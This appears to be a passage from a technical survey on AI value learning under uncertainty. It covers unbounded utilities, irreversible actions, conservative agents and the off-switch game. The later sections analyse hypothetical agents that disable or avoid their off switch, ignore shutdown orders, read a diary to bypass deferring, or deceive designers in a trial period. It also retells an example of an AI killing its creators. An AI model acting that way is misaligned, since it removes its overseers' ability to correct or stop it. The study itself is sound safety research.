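A simplicity prior over functions with unrestricted scales also lets functions multiplied by huge numbers dominate the average. The description "a googol (10¹⁰⁰) times U" is nearly as short as the description of U. If the multiplication takes 30 extra bits, the new candidate is about a billion times less likely than U, but its utilities are 10¹⁰⁰ times as large. A candidate with an even larger multiplier that is also short to describe then dominates that one. Designers who want to use every computable function therefore have to treat all positive multiples of a function as one candidate and choose a scale for it, or limit the size of all utilities in advance.

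Expected utility can be infinite or undefined even when the agent considers only one utility function. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability and has a computable utility function that depends only on what the agent perceives. He proves that if this function has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is infinite or undefined. If the function has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined.

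The proof works because short programs can output enormous numbers. If environment n had probability 2^(−n) and utility 3ⁿ, it would add 1.5ⁿ to the expected utility, and the sum would grow without limit. A prior whose probabilities fell fast enough would make this sum converge. But de Blanc uses the largest number that any of the first n programs can output, which eventually outgrows every computable function. The prior's probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate, so infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility.

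If one candidate utility function is unbounded and gives every action an infinite or undefined expected utility, then a value learner's overall expected utilities are also infinite or undefined, and it has no basis for choosing. This is true even if that candidate has a probability of 0.001 and all the others are bounded.

De Blanc lists four possible solutions. Designers could use a utility function that doesn't depend only on perceptions, though its expected utility might not exist either. They could use certain uncomputable functions, or exclude some computable environments. The simplest solution is to bound the utility function, which guarantees that the sums converge. But an agent whose utility is close to the upper bound can gain almost nothing by doubling the number of good lives, and someone has to decide at what point that happens.

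### When no single utility function is correct

So far we have assumed that one candidate utility function is correct and that the agent lacks the evidence to identify it. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley argues that there may be no satisfactory utility function for decisions about large numbers of people.

He draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others, most of which follow the same pattern. Population A is small and very happy. Population B contains the same people, each slightly happier, plus a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. B doesn't seem worse than A. Population C has the same people as B, but welfare is shared equally and the total is slightly higher. C seems at least as good as B. But C is a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living, and most people think A is better.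 No utility function can satisfy all three judgements, because it would have to value B at least as highly as A, C at least as highly as B, and A more highly than C.

Learning from people doesn't solve this, since supervisors who compare the populations two at a time will give the same circular answers. If the agent must have a single ranking, it has to violate one of the judgements. One response is to accept the least bad violation, and some philosophers accept that C is better than A. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a machine while people disagree so much.

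He proposes instead that the agent's objective be uncertain, in one of two forms. The first is a *partial order*, in which the agent may treat two outcomes as incomparable. It must leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. For instance, if B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The second form is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the three probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. For a circle of n + 1 judgements, the bound is 1/(n + 1).

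A value learner already has a distribution over rankings, but it averages its candidates into an effective utility function. That function ranks A, B and C, so it violates one of the judgements. Eckersley instead suggests rules such as choosing the action most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. This rule needs no common unit, but it ignores how much is at stake. If the probability that the owner likes peanuts were 0.9, the drone would bring them, however harmful a mistake would be.

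He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and having several candidate utility functions isn't enough to guarantee it, because an agent that averages them and can learn nothing more about which is correct behaves exactly like an agent with a single fixed goal.

Individuals may also have preferences that no utility function represents. Suppose a woman is torn between a job as a teacher and one as an architect, and chooses each half the time. A noisily rational learner concludes that she values them equally. If so, a pay rise for the teaching job should make her choose it more often, but she may remain just as torn. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that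 a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the learner, because she may reverse her choice. They point out that when training relies on people's comparisons of two answers, those people usually have no way to say that neither is better.

Their solution drops the assumption that people can compare every pair of options and also allows *lexicographic* utilities, in which no amount of a less important good makes up for any loss of a more important one. For example, a drone that always put quiet before speed would fly for an extra hour to save one decibel. An ordinary utility function assigns one number to each outcome and can't represent such preferences in general, so even the set of all computable utility functions may leave out what somebody wants. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses agents with a list of reward functions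 in a fixed order of importance. It describes such a list as easier to interpret in terms of different moral reasons than a single function, but describes it as unusual for the relative importance of the reasons never to vary.

When the utility functions represent different people's preferences, the weights may be shares of influence rather than probabilities. Suppose two people share the drone, and one wants speed while the other wants quiet. If the designers have settled on a common scale, they might reasonably give each person's function a weight of 0.5. But neither person is mistaken, so there is no fact about which function is correct. If the drone treats the weights as probabilities and updates them, a few remarks from one owner could leave the other with no influence.

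## Irreversible actions taken before much has been learned

The agent starts out knowing little about which candidate utility function is correct, however well designers choose the candidates, weights and scales. The convergence theorems describe its posterior after a great deal of evidence, but its first actions depend on the prior, and it may be unable to undo some of them.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. If it chooses wrongly, it finds out immediately but can't undo the choice. A common standard of success, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. An agent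 stuck with low reward meets this standard because all its remaining actions are equally good.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that agents guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal must try everything infinitely often. If one of the things they can try is fatal, they end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that they can no longer destroy themselves.

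According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward explores too little to be asymptotically optimal and can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely. It may therefore avoid hell, an inescapable state of minimal reward, but only if its prior gives that danger enough weight. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior kept AIXI on one policy by giving too much weight to the risk that deviating would lead to hell, but a prior that gave a real hell almost no weight would let AIXI enter it.

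### Lost options and mere costs

An act is *irreversible* here if it rules out some outcome that at least one candidate utility function values. A merely wasteful act lowers utility but leaves the same outcomes available. If the drone leaves a sandwich at the wrong door, it wastes one delivery but can go to the right door tomorrow. If it saws down a hundred-year-old pear tree that blocks its shortest route, nothing it does later will bring the tree back in its owner's lifetime.

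Whether an act is irreversible in this sense depends on the agent's candidate utility functions. Pulling up a weed is as permanent as felling a tree, but an agent counts no loss if all its candidates ignore the weed. An irreversible loss can also be small. Fifty misplaced sandwiches may matter more to the drone's owner than one broken cup, but the drone will stop misplacing sandwiches once it learns where they belong, while nothing it learns can reduce the loss of the cup.

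### When the agent should wait

Suppose the owner is away for a week. Under one candidate utility function, which has probability p, the tree doesn't matter, and felling it is worth 1 because later deliveries will be quicker. Under the other, felling it is worth −L. Leaving it alone is worth 0 under both. When the owner returns, the drone will learn for certain which candidate is correct, but by then felling the tree will be worth only d < 1 under the first. A d of 0.9 could represent a week of slower deliveries or a 10% chance that the opportunity will have gone.

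Felling the tree now has an expected utility of p − (1 − p)L. If the drone waits, it will fell the tree only if it learns that the tree doesn't matter, so waiting is worth d · p. Waiting is better when d · p is greater than p − (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

(1 − p)L > (1 − d)p

The left side is the expected loss the drone avoids by waiting, and the right side is the expected gain it gives up by waiting.

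With p = 0.99 and d = 0.9, the drone waits only if L is above 0.1 × 0.99/0.01 = 9.9. If L is 5, felling the tree at once is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 and waiting is worth 0.891, so the drone fells the tree before the owner comes home.

The owner may also be slow to answer. If an answer arrives each week with probability r, the drone can keep waiting until it comes, and waiting is worth p · dr/(1 − d(1 − r)). The table shows how the threshold for L changes.

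| Probability p that the tree doesn't matter | Discount d per week | Chance r of an answer each week | The drone waits if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 35 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 1 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | It never waits |

The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option value*. It is a form of the value of information in which the evidence arrives by itself, but the agent loses some utility by waiting for it. With L = 50 and the figures in the third row, felling the tree is worth 0.49 and waiting is worth 0.891, so the option is worth about 0.4. If a nursery could replace the tree with an identical one, at a total loss of 5 in utility, the drone could fell the tree and limit its loss to 5 if it later learned that the tree mattered. Felling would again be worth 0.94, which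 is more than waiting is worth, so the drone would have no reason to wait.

### Whether uncertainty alone makes an agent careful

Being unsure of its goal does not by itself make an agent careful. In the table, a drone with even odds waits to avoid a loss of only 0.11, but the drone with p = 0.99, which is also uncertain, fells the tree if L is 5. A drone's caution depends on its prior, how fast it expects to learn and how heavily it discounts the future, and designers could get any of these wrong.

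If the drone expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to wait, and with p = 0.99 it fells the tree whenever L is below 99. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an AI must represent its uncertainty about a person's utility to remain under the supervision of someone with limited rationality. They present this as a necessary condition, so the AI may also need other things.

Doing nothing can also destroy an option. Suppose a drone is deciding whether to cut down a pear tree that leans over a neighbour's greenhouse. It has to compare the irreversible loss of the tree with the irreversible loss of the greenhouse if the tree falls, and being unsure of its goal doesn't favour either choice.

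An overconfident prior is probably the greatest danger. Suppose the designers are only 50% sure that the tree doesn't matter, and the drone's 0.99 is a mistake. With L = 5, felling the tree is worth 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 by the designers' probabilities, and waiting is worth 0.45. The drone fells the tree because it expects to gain 0.049 compared with waiting, but by the designers' probabilities the expected result is a loss of 2.45.

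### Judging the agent by its designers' uncertainty

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* for using the designers' probabilities in such comparisons. The designers chose the agent's prior, so the prior is part of what they need to evaluate. If they evaluated the agent using its own prior, a badly built agent could pass.

Marklund and colleagues treat the correct reward function as random from the designer's point of view. Part of the designer's uncertainty is *empirical*, meaning that they lack facts about the world. The rest is *specification uncertainty*, meaning that they don't know which reward function is correct. The paper assumes that a designer with enough time could write out their preferences as a program. Before starting, the designer doesn't know which program they would write, and this uncertainty gives a probability distribution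 over reward functions. A design's performance is its expected total reward, averaged over this distribution and over the designer's uncertainty about the environment. The figure of −2 for felling the tree is such an average.

To separate a catastrophe from a disappointment, they compare performance with two reference values. *Baseline value*, V₀, is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. More exactly, its probability distribution is independent of the correct reward function and has the shortest description as a program. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

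V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V₀

A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, so its performance is η-catastrophic only for very small η. At η = 1, the agent has lost the baseline's entire advantage over an arbitrary state of the world.

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one square the designer wants to be near and another the designer wants to avoid. Past human activity has brought the starting position close to the good square, and further activity tends to bring the current position closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9, half the baseline, is 0.5-catastrophic.

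A larger example uses the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A program of 12 symbols can choose a random block for each of a billion cells. The result almost certainly contains no city, so a designer who had spent years building one would lose it. It almost certainly doesn't contain a city of giant spiders either, the worst outcome for a designer terrified of them. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that cause harm as a by-product of some other goal, so they want a standard much worse than the status quo but much better than what a malicious agent would bring about.

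The Minecraft argument is informal, and the definition depends on the programming language, as a simplicity prior does. The paper dismisses a language as pathological if the ideal city has the shortest description in it. Averaging also hides rare disasters. A design that matches the baseline 99% of the time and falls to the orthogonal value the other 1% is only 0.01-catastrophic, and if it beats the baseline by enough in the 99%, it isn't catastrophic at all. Still, the definition helps explain why an uncertain agent should hesitate to disturb things. People have usually shaped the present state to suit themselves, so a pear tree in a well-kept garden is probably there because somebody wants it.

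### Changing the agent's rule

Designers who don't trust their prior can change how the agent chooses. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent plans for the worst of its more probable hypotheses. In *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), it incurs a penalty for changing its ability to pursue other goals. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), it consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations.

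| Rule | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the policy with the best worst case among the most probable world-models (Cohen and Hutter) | The agent is probably never the first to cause a given kind of unprecedented event | No practical algorithm for complex worlds; the agent avoids good novelties too |
| Subtract a penalty for changes in what the agent could achieve for other goals (Turner and colleagues) | No proof of safety, but fewer side effects in simulations | Less reward on some tasks, and inactivity if the penalty is too large |
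| Ask a mentor when the situation is unlike earlier ones (Plaut and colleagues) | The agent comes to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, with ever rarer questions | A competent mentor who is always available, and situations in which similar cases call for similar actions |

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which predict its rewards and other observations. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then calculates each policy's lowest expected reward across these models, and follows the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

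A similar rule could apply to candidate utility functions. For the drone with p = 0.99 and L = 5, if β = 0.95, the first candidate's probability alone exceeds β, so the drone ignores the other candidate and fells the tree. If β = 0.995, the drone considers both candidates. Felling the tree is then worth −5 at worst and waiting 0, so the drone waits. A pessimistic agent therefore still needs a prior that gives the dangerous possibility more weight than 1 − β, the fraction it ignores.

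Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can let a mentor choose an action for it. The agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor acts if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of consulting the mentor approaches zero.

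The main safety result covers any event E that has never happened. The designers don't need to be able to describe E, but it must be simple enough to recognize within the limits of the agent's class of world-models.

1. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an environment that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.
2. While E hasn't happened, μ and μ_E predict the same observations, so evidence never changes the ratio of their probabilities.
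3. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.
4. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is therefore at least 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E), where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E.

The last step implies that the agent may have to be very pessimistic. If μ_E starts with a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that letting the mentor act for a long time first could make these probabilities much larger.

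The proof applies equally to good and bad events, so this agent would be as unlikely to cause the first cure for a disease as the first disaster, unless the mentor did it. The agent can still improve on the mentor without causing anything new. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better one. But the agent is practical only with very simple sets of models, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long it takes to match the mentor. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which an extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

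Cohen and Hutter's agent sees its rewards, so it can discard models that predict them badly. But a value learner can't rule out a candidate utility function that fits all the evidence and rates something harmless as terrible, so under this rule it may remain cautious about that thing forever.

### Penalizing lost options

Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation*, doesn't need probabilities for the candidates. The designers supply a main reward function R and some auxiliary ones, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could expect by auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

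R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

The number λ controls the strength of the penalty. The idea is that different goals tend to require the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals probably stays able to pursue the correct one, even if the correct goal isn't on the list. For instance, breaking a factory's equipment hinders nearly every goal that involves making something.

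Suppose the drone has three auxiliary functions, each with an attainable value of 10 if the drone does nothing, and felling the tree lowers one of these values to 4. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 6/30 = 0.13. If felling the tree earns 1 and the only alternative earns nothing, the drone still fells it. If the drone can instead earn 0.95 by flying round the tree, it does that. With this λ, the penalty protects the tree only when the drone has an alternative that earns nearly as much.

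Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, each designed to elicit a particular mistake. In one, an agent that takes the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out again. The full method got the best outcome in all five gridworlds. An earlier method, which penalizes making states unreachable, did so in three, and an ordinary learner did so in two. Five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects.

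In one gridworld, agents earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. One version of the penalty compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. An agent with this penalty saved the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it kept being penalized while the vase was intact. The full method avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. It penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, since an agent could otherwise increase its power without penalty.

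*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger simulation where patterns of living cells grow and die on a grid. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and side effects are measured by how much it disturbs green cells that its reward function ignores. The method used a single auxiliary function, which a neural network derived from images of the grid. The table compares the method with an ordinary learning algorithm that had no penalty.

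| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, with few green cells nearby | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Equal |
| Create cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A simpler penalty for any change to the grid prevented more side effects in two of the static tasks but reduced reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned nothing.

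The penalty can't protect against an agent's earliest actions, because the agent must first learn how each action affects its other options. In SafeLife, the penalty applied only after the agent had spent 1.1 million steps, normally out of 5 million, exploring and training its auxiliary estimates. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. In the gridworlds, a penalty weight λ above 1 stopped the agent from reaching its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and removed every other option. In SafeLife, agents with a large λ stopped moving altogether.

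Designers can start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method for adjusting λ automatically while the agent runs, and proves a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits harms that people can absorb occasionally, but not irreversible ones. Under a limit of one bad outcome in a hundred, the agent could still destroy the owner's only pear tree on its first day.

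### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the agent a stricter target than a low average rate of harm. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what the mentor would do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and it tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per step, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

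In general, an agent that asks its mentor for help more and more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This changes if the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a family that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless. Then the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and its rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. Both results assume *local generalization*: if the agent uses the mentor's action for situation x′ in a similar situation x, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

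This agent never observes its payoffs, and its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions, so the method is unusually suitable for an agent that can't observe utility. It also helps with an overconfident prior, because the agent asks when a situation is new to it rather than when its probabilities are close to even. A drone that had never felled a tree would ask before felling one, even if it were 99% sure that the tree didn't matter.

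The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in an unlimited environment without resets. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor approaches zero, but possibly very slowly. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the average shortfall after a million steps is about 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten.

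Similarity is also hard to define for human values. If the drone trimmed a hedge last month with the mentor's approval, felling the tree might count as similar under a measure based on tools and plants, so the drone wouldn't ask. As with the compulsory phone call, the drone would also have a reason to evade the rule whenever it thought the answer wasn't worth the wait.

Cohen and Hutter warn that someone who only watches an agent may not recognize a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. Plaut's mentors avoid part of this problem because they demonstrate what they would do rather than approve the agent's plan. But a mentor has to be available when the agent asks for help. The drone can leave the tree standing until its owner gets home, while a surgical robot that meets something unfamiliar halfway through an operation may have no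 safe way to wait.

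## When uncertainty about utility makes an agent defer to a person

Even when no rule requires it to, a value learner may leave a decision to a person if it expects the person's choice to serve the correct utility function better than its own guess would. Such an agent would also want to keep its off switch, because the switch lets a person decide whether to stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent has this reason to defer. Its model is a simple *assistance game*, a type of problem the same researchers had introduced as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL). A person and a robot share one utility function, but only the person knows it. The robot is therefore a value learner whose evidence is what the person does.

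The robot is considering an act whose utility to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options.

| What the robot does | What follows | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | The robot bypasses the off switch, so the person can't stop it | E[U] |
| Switches itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Defers | The robot announces the act and waits, and the person permits it or presses the switch | E[max(U, 0)] if the person is rational |

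A rational person permits the act when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so deferring yields the higher of U and 0. On average, this is at least as good as either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, where the information here is the person's choice.

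Suppose the drone could clear out its owner's shed to make a landing bay. With probability 0.6 the shed contains junk, and clearing it is worth 10. With probability 0.4 it contains things she wants to keep, and clearing it is worth −8. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the drone defers, she lets it clear out junk but switches it off if it would clear out things she wants to keep. Being switched off is worth 0, so deferring has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The drone would therefore give up as much as 3.2 in expected utility to keep the switch working.

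The agent would not protect a switch that only lightning could trip. If lightning tripped the switch 40% of the time, regardless of what was in the shed, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, less than the 2.8 from clearing the shed at once. The owner also presses the switch 40% of the time, but only when clearing the shed would be a mistake.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², deferring beats the better of the other two options by

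Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person permits an act worth U, π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choice depends on U. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. If the person is rational and U has a mean of 1, Δ is about 0.40 when σ is 2, 0.08 when σ is 1 and 0.004 when σ is 0.5. A robot that is nearly sure of U therefore gains very little by deferring to a rational person, though it loses nothing.

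### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off, because it knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler's choice is poor evidence that it should do something else.

Suppose the drone's owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever is in the shed. Deferring is then worth

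0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than 2.8 only while e is below about 0.35. The limit changes as the drone learns more about the shed.

| Probability that the shed contains junk | Best option without the owner | Gain from deferring if she never errs | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Switch itself off (0) | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | Act (2.8) | 3.2 | 0.35 |
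| 0.9 | Act (8.2) | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | Act (9.82) | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.999 | Act (9.982) | 0.008 | 0.0008 |

When the drone assigns a probability of 0.99 to the shed containing junk, it defers only to an owner who is right more than 99.2% of the time. Suppose she errs 5% of the time, and the drone sees her press the switch. The odds that the shed contains junk fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and clearing it still has an expected utility of about 7.1. The drone would think her order was probably a mistake, so it has no reason to let her give it.

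Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers determine the robot's best option, whatever the shape of its beliefs. They are the probability that the act is good, its average utility if it is good and if it is bad, and the person's chance of choosing correctly in each case. In the shed example, deferring is worth

6 − 6e₁ − 3.2e₂

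where e₁ is the probability that the owner forbids a good clearance and e₂ the probability that she permits a bad one. If she permitted everything, deferring would be worth 2.8, the same as acting. The drone can lose by deferring only when she stops it from doing something good. A nervous owner who never permits a bad clearance but forbids more than 53% of good ones therefore gives the drone a reason to disable the switch, while a careless owner who permits nearly everything does not.

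Designers could make the robot more uncertain about utility so that it defers more, but it would then make worse use of what it knows. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

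### When the person knows nothing the robot doesn't

The drone moves down the table as it gathers evidence in favour of clearing the shed. It defers only while its owner knows something about U that the drone doesn't, and only if her choice is reliable enough to reveal what she knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite color but isn't sure what that color is. (CHAI is Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.) The people who built the AI point out that if it lets them shut it down, they will fill the universe with things they like, many of them in the right color. The AI asks them their favourite color, and after they tell it, it kills them and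 makes the paperclips.

For the AI, staying on and getting the information another way was better than deferring. The drone may have a similar option. Suppose it can disable the switch, read its owner's diary to learn for certain what is in the shed, and then decide. This is worth 6, minus whatever the drone loses by getting at the diary. Deferring to an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.08, so the drone prefers the diary if that loss is less than 0.92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The person's choice is the only source of information in their game, and a robot with other sources may have an incentive to disable its switch and learn from them before deciding.

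One reply is that a robot with a correct posterior *should* stop deferring. When the drone is 99% sure that acting is good and its owner errs 5% of the time, acting is worth 9.82 and deferring 9.40. If the drone's probabilities are right, the owner loses 0.42 on average by keeping the final say, much as the toddler would.

But the designers want an off switch in case the posterior is wrong. Berk's theorem implies that a learner with a faulty human model can become nearly certain of the wrong candidate. Suppose the designers think there is a 10% chance that this has happened and that the act is really worth −8. By their probabilities, acting is worth 0.9 × 9.82 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.04, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 9.40 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 8 = 8.42. They would therefore want the drone to defer. The drone has already allowed for every error that its prior covers, and it would still rather act.

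Astral Codex Ten also reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell rejects the complaint that learning values only moves the problem of specifying them. He compares it to dismissing an algorithm for square roots because somebody had to write the algorithm. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but replies that if the robot learns the wrong utility function, having learned it doesn't make the robot easier to shut down. Russell maintains that the robot would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. Those reasons hold only if the robot's doubts are well placed, so the two seem to disagree mainly about how likely designers are to achieve that.

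### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the designers have made a mistake that the robot's prior doesn't allow for. The robot can choose a safe act worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The robot hears the person's orders but decides for itself whether to follow them. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error and values the risky act at 2 + 52θ.

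| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 1 | 1 |
| Risky act, true utility | 2 | −50 |
| Risky act, as the faulty robot scores it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot scores the risky act above the safe one for both values of θ, so although it is uncertain about θ, nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. With probability 0.05 the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 then contributes −2.5 to the expected utility. The other cases contribute at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so the expected utility is negative whatever the person does. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that order too.

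Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person first orders the safe act, then orders a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky act. The utility is 1 if the robot is correct and 0 if it is faulty, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the person can give the order. If it can, the faulty robot avoids that situation and still performs the risky act, so the expected utility is negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes even the correct robot shut itself down, an outcome with utility 0. Compensating the robot for the utility it loses by shutting down, as in Armstrong's proposal for changing an agent's goal, works in Carey's example if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's utility. It fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises that utility, for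 instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

Carey chose the numbers for illustration, and if the possible loss were 20 instead of 50, the robot without hard-coded shutdown would have an expected utility of 0.45. But the example shows that uncertainty about θ gives no protection against an error in the formula containing θ. Carey concludes that a robot kept correctable by uncertainty alone would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the prior and reward function are wrong.

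Carey writes that Milli and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot with a correct posterior never lowers the person's expected reward by disobeying. They also proposed a trial period to detect faulty models. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicted them. If the predictions were good, the robot starts to use its own judgement. Otherwise, it obeys from then on.

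Carey describes a robot that would pass this trial and still be dangerous. Its model treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The person orders the good one every time, and the model predicts every order. Once the trial is over, the robot performs the bad one forever, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down again.

### Deferring after learning from choices

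*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds learning to the original off-switch game, which has none. The person first sends the robot a message made up of choices between pairs of options, for example about how much butter to put in a risotto. The robot uses these choices to form a posterior over the person's utilities. It then proposes something new and can act on the proposal, drop it or defer to the person.

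| | Robot is certain of the utilities | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person always chooses correctly | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the robot's uncertainty is large enough compared with the person's errors |

The tie in the first cell disappears if the person loses even a little utility by answering. A robot that is certain about utility then never defers, even to somebody who is always right.

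In 1,000 simulated cases, robots learned from 30 noisy choices, using methods that represented the posterior differently. A robot that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred, while robots that kept some measure of their uncertainty did. How well they approximated the posterior made little difference to their decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use learning methods that give only a single estimate of utility, such as ordinary neural networks.

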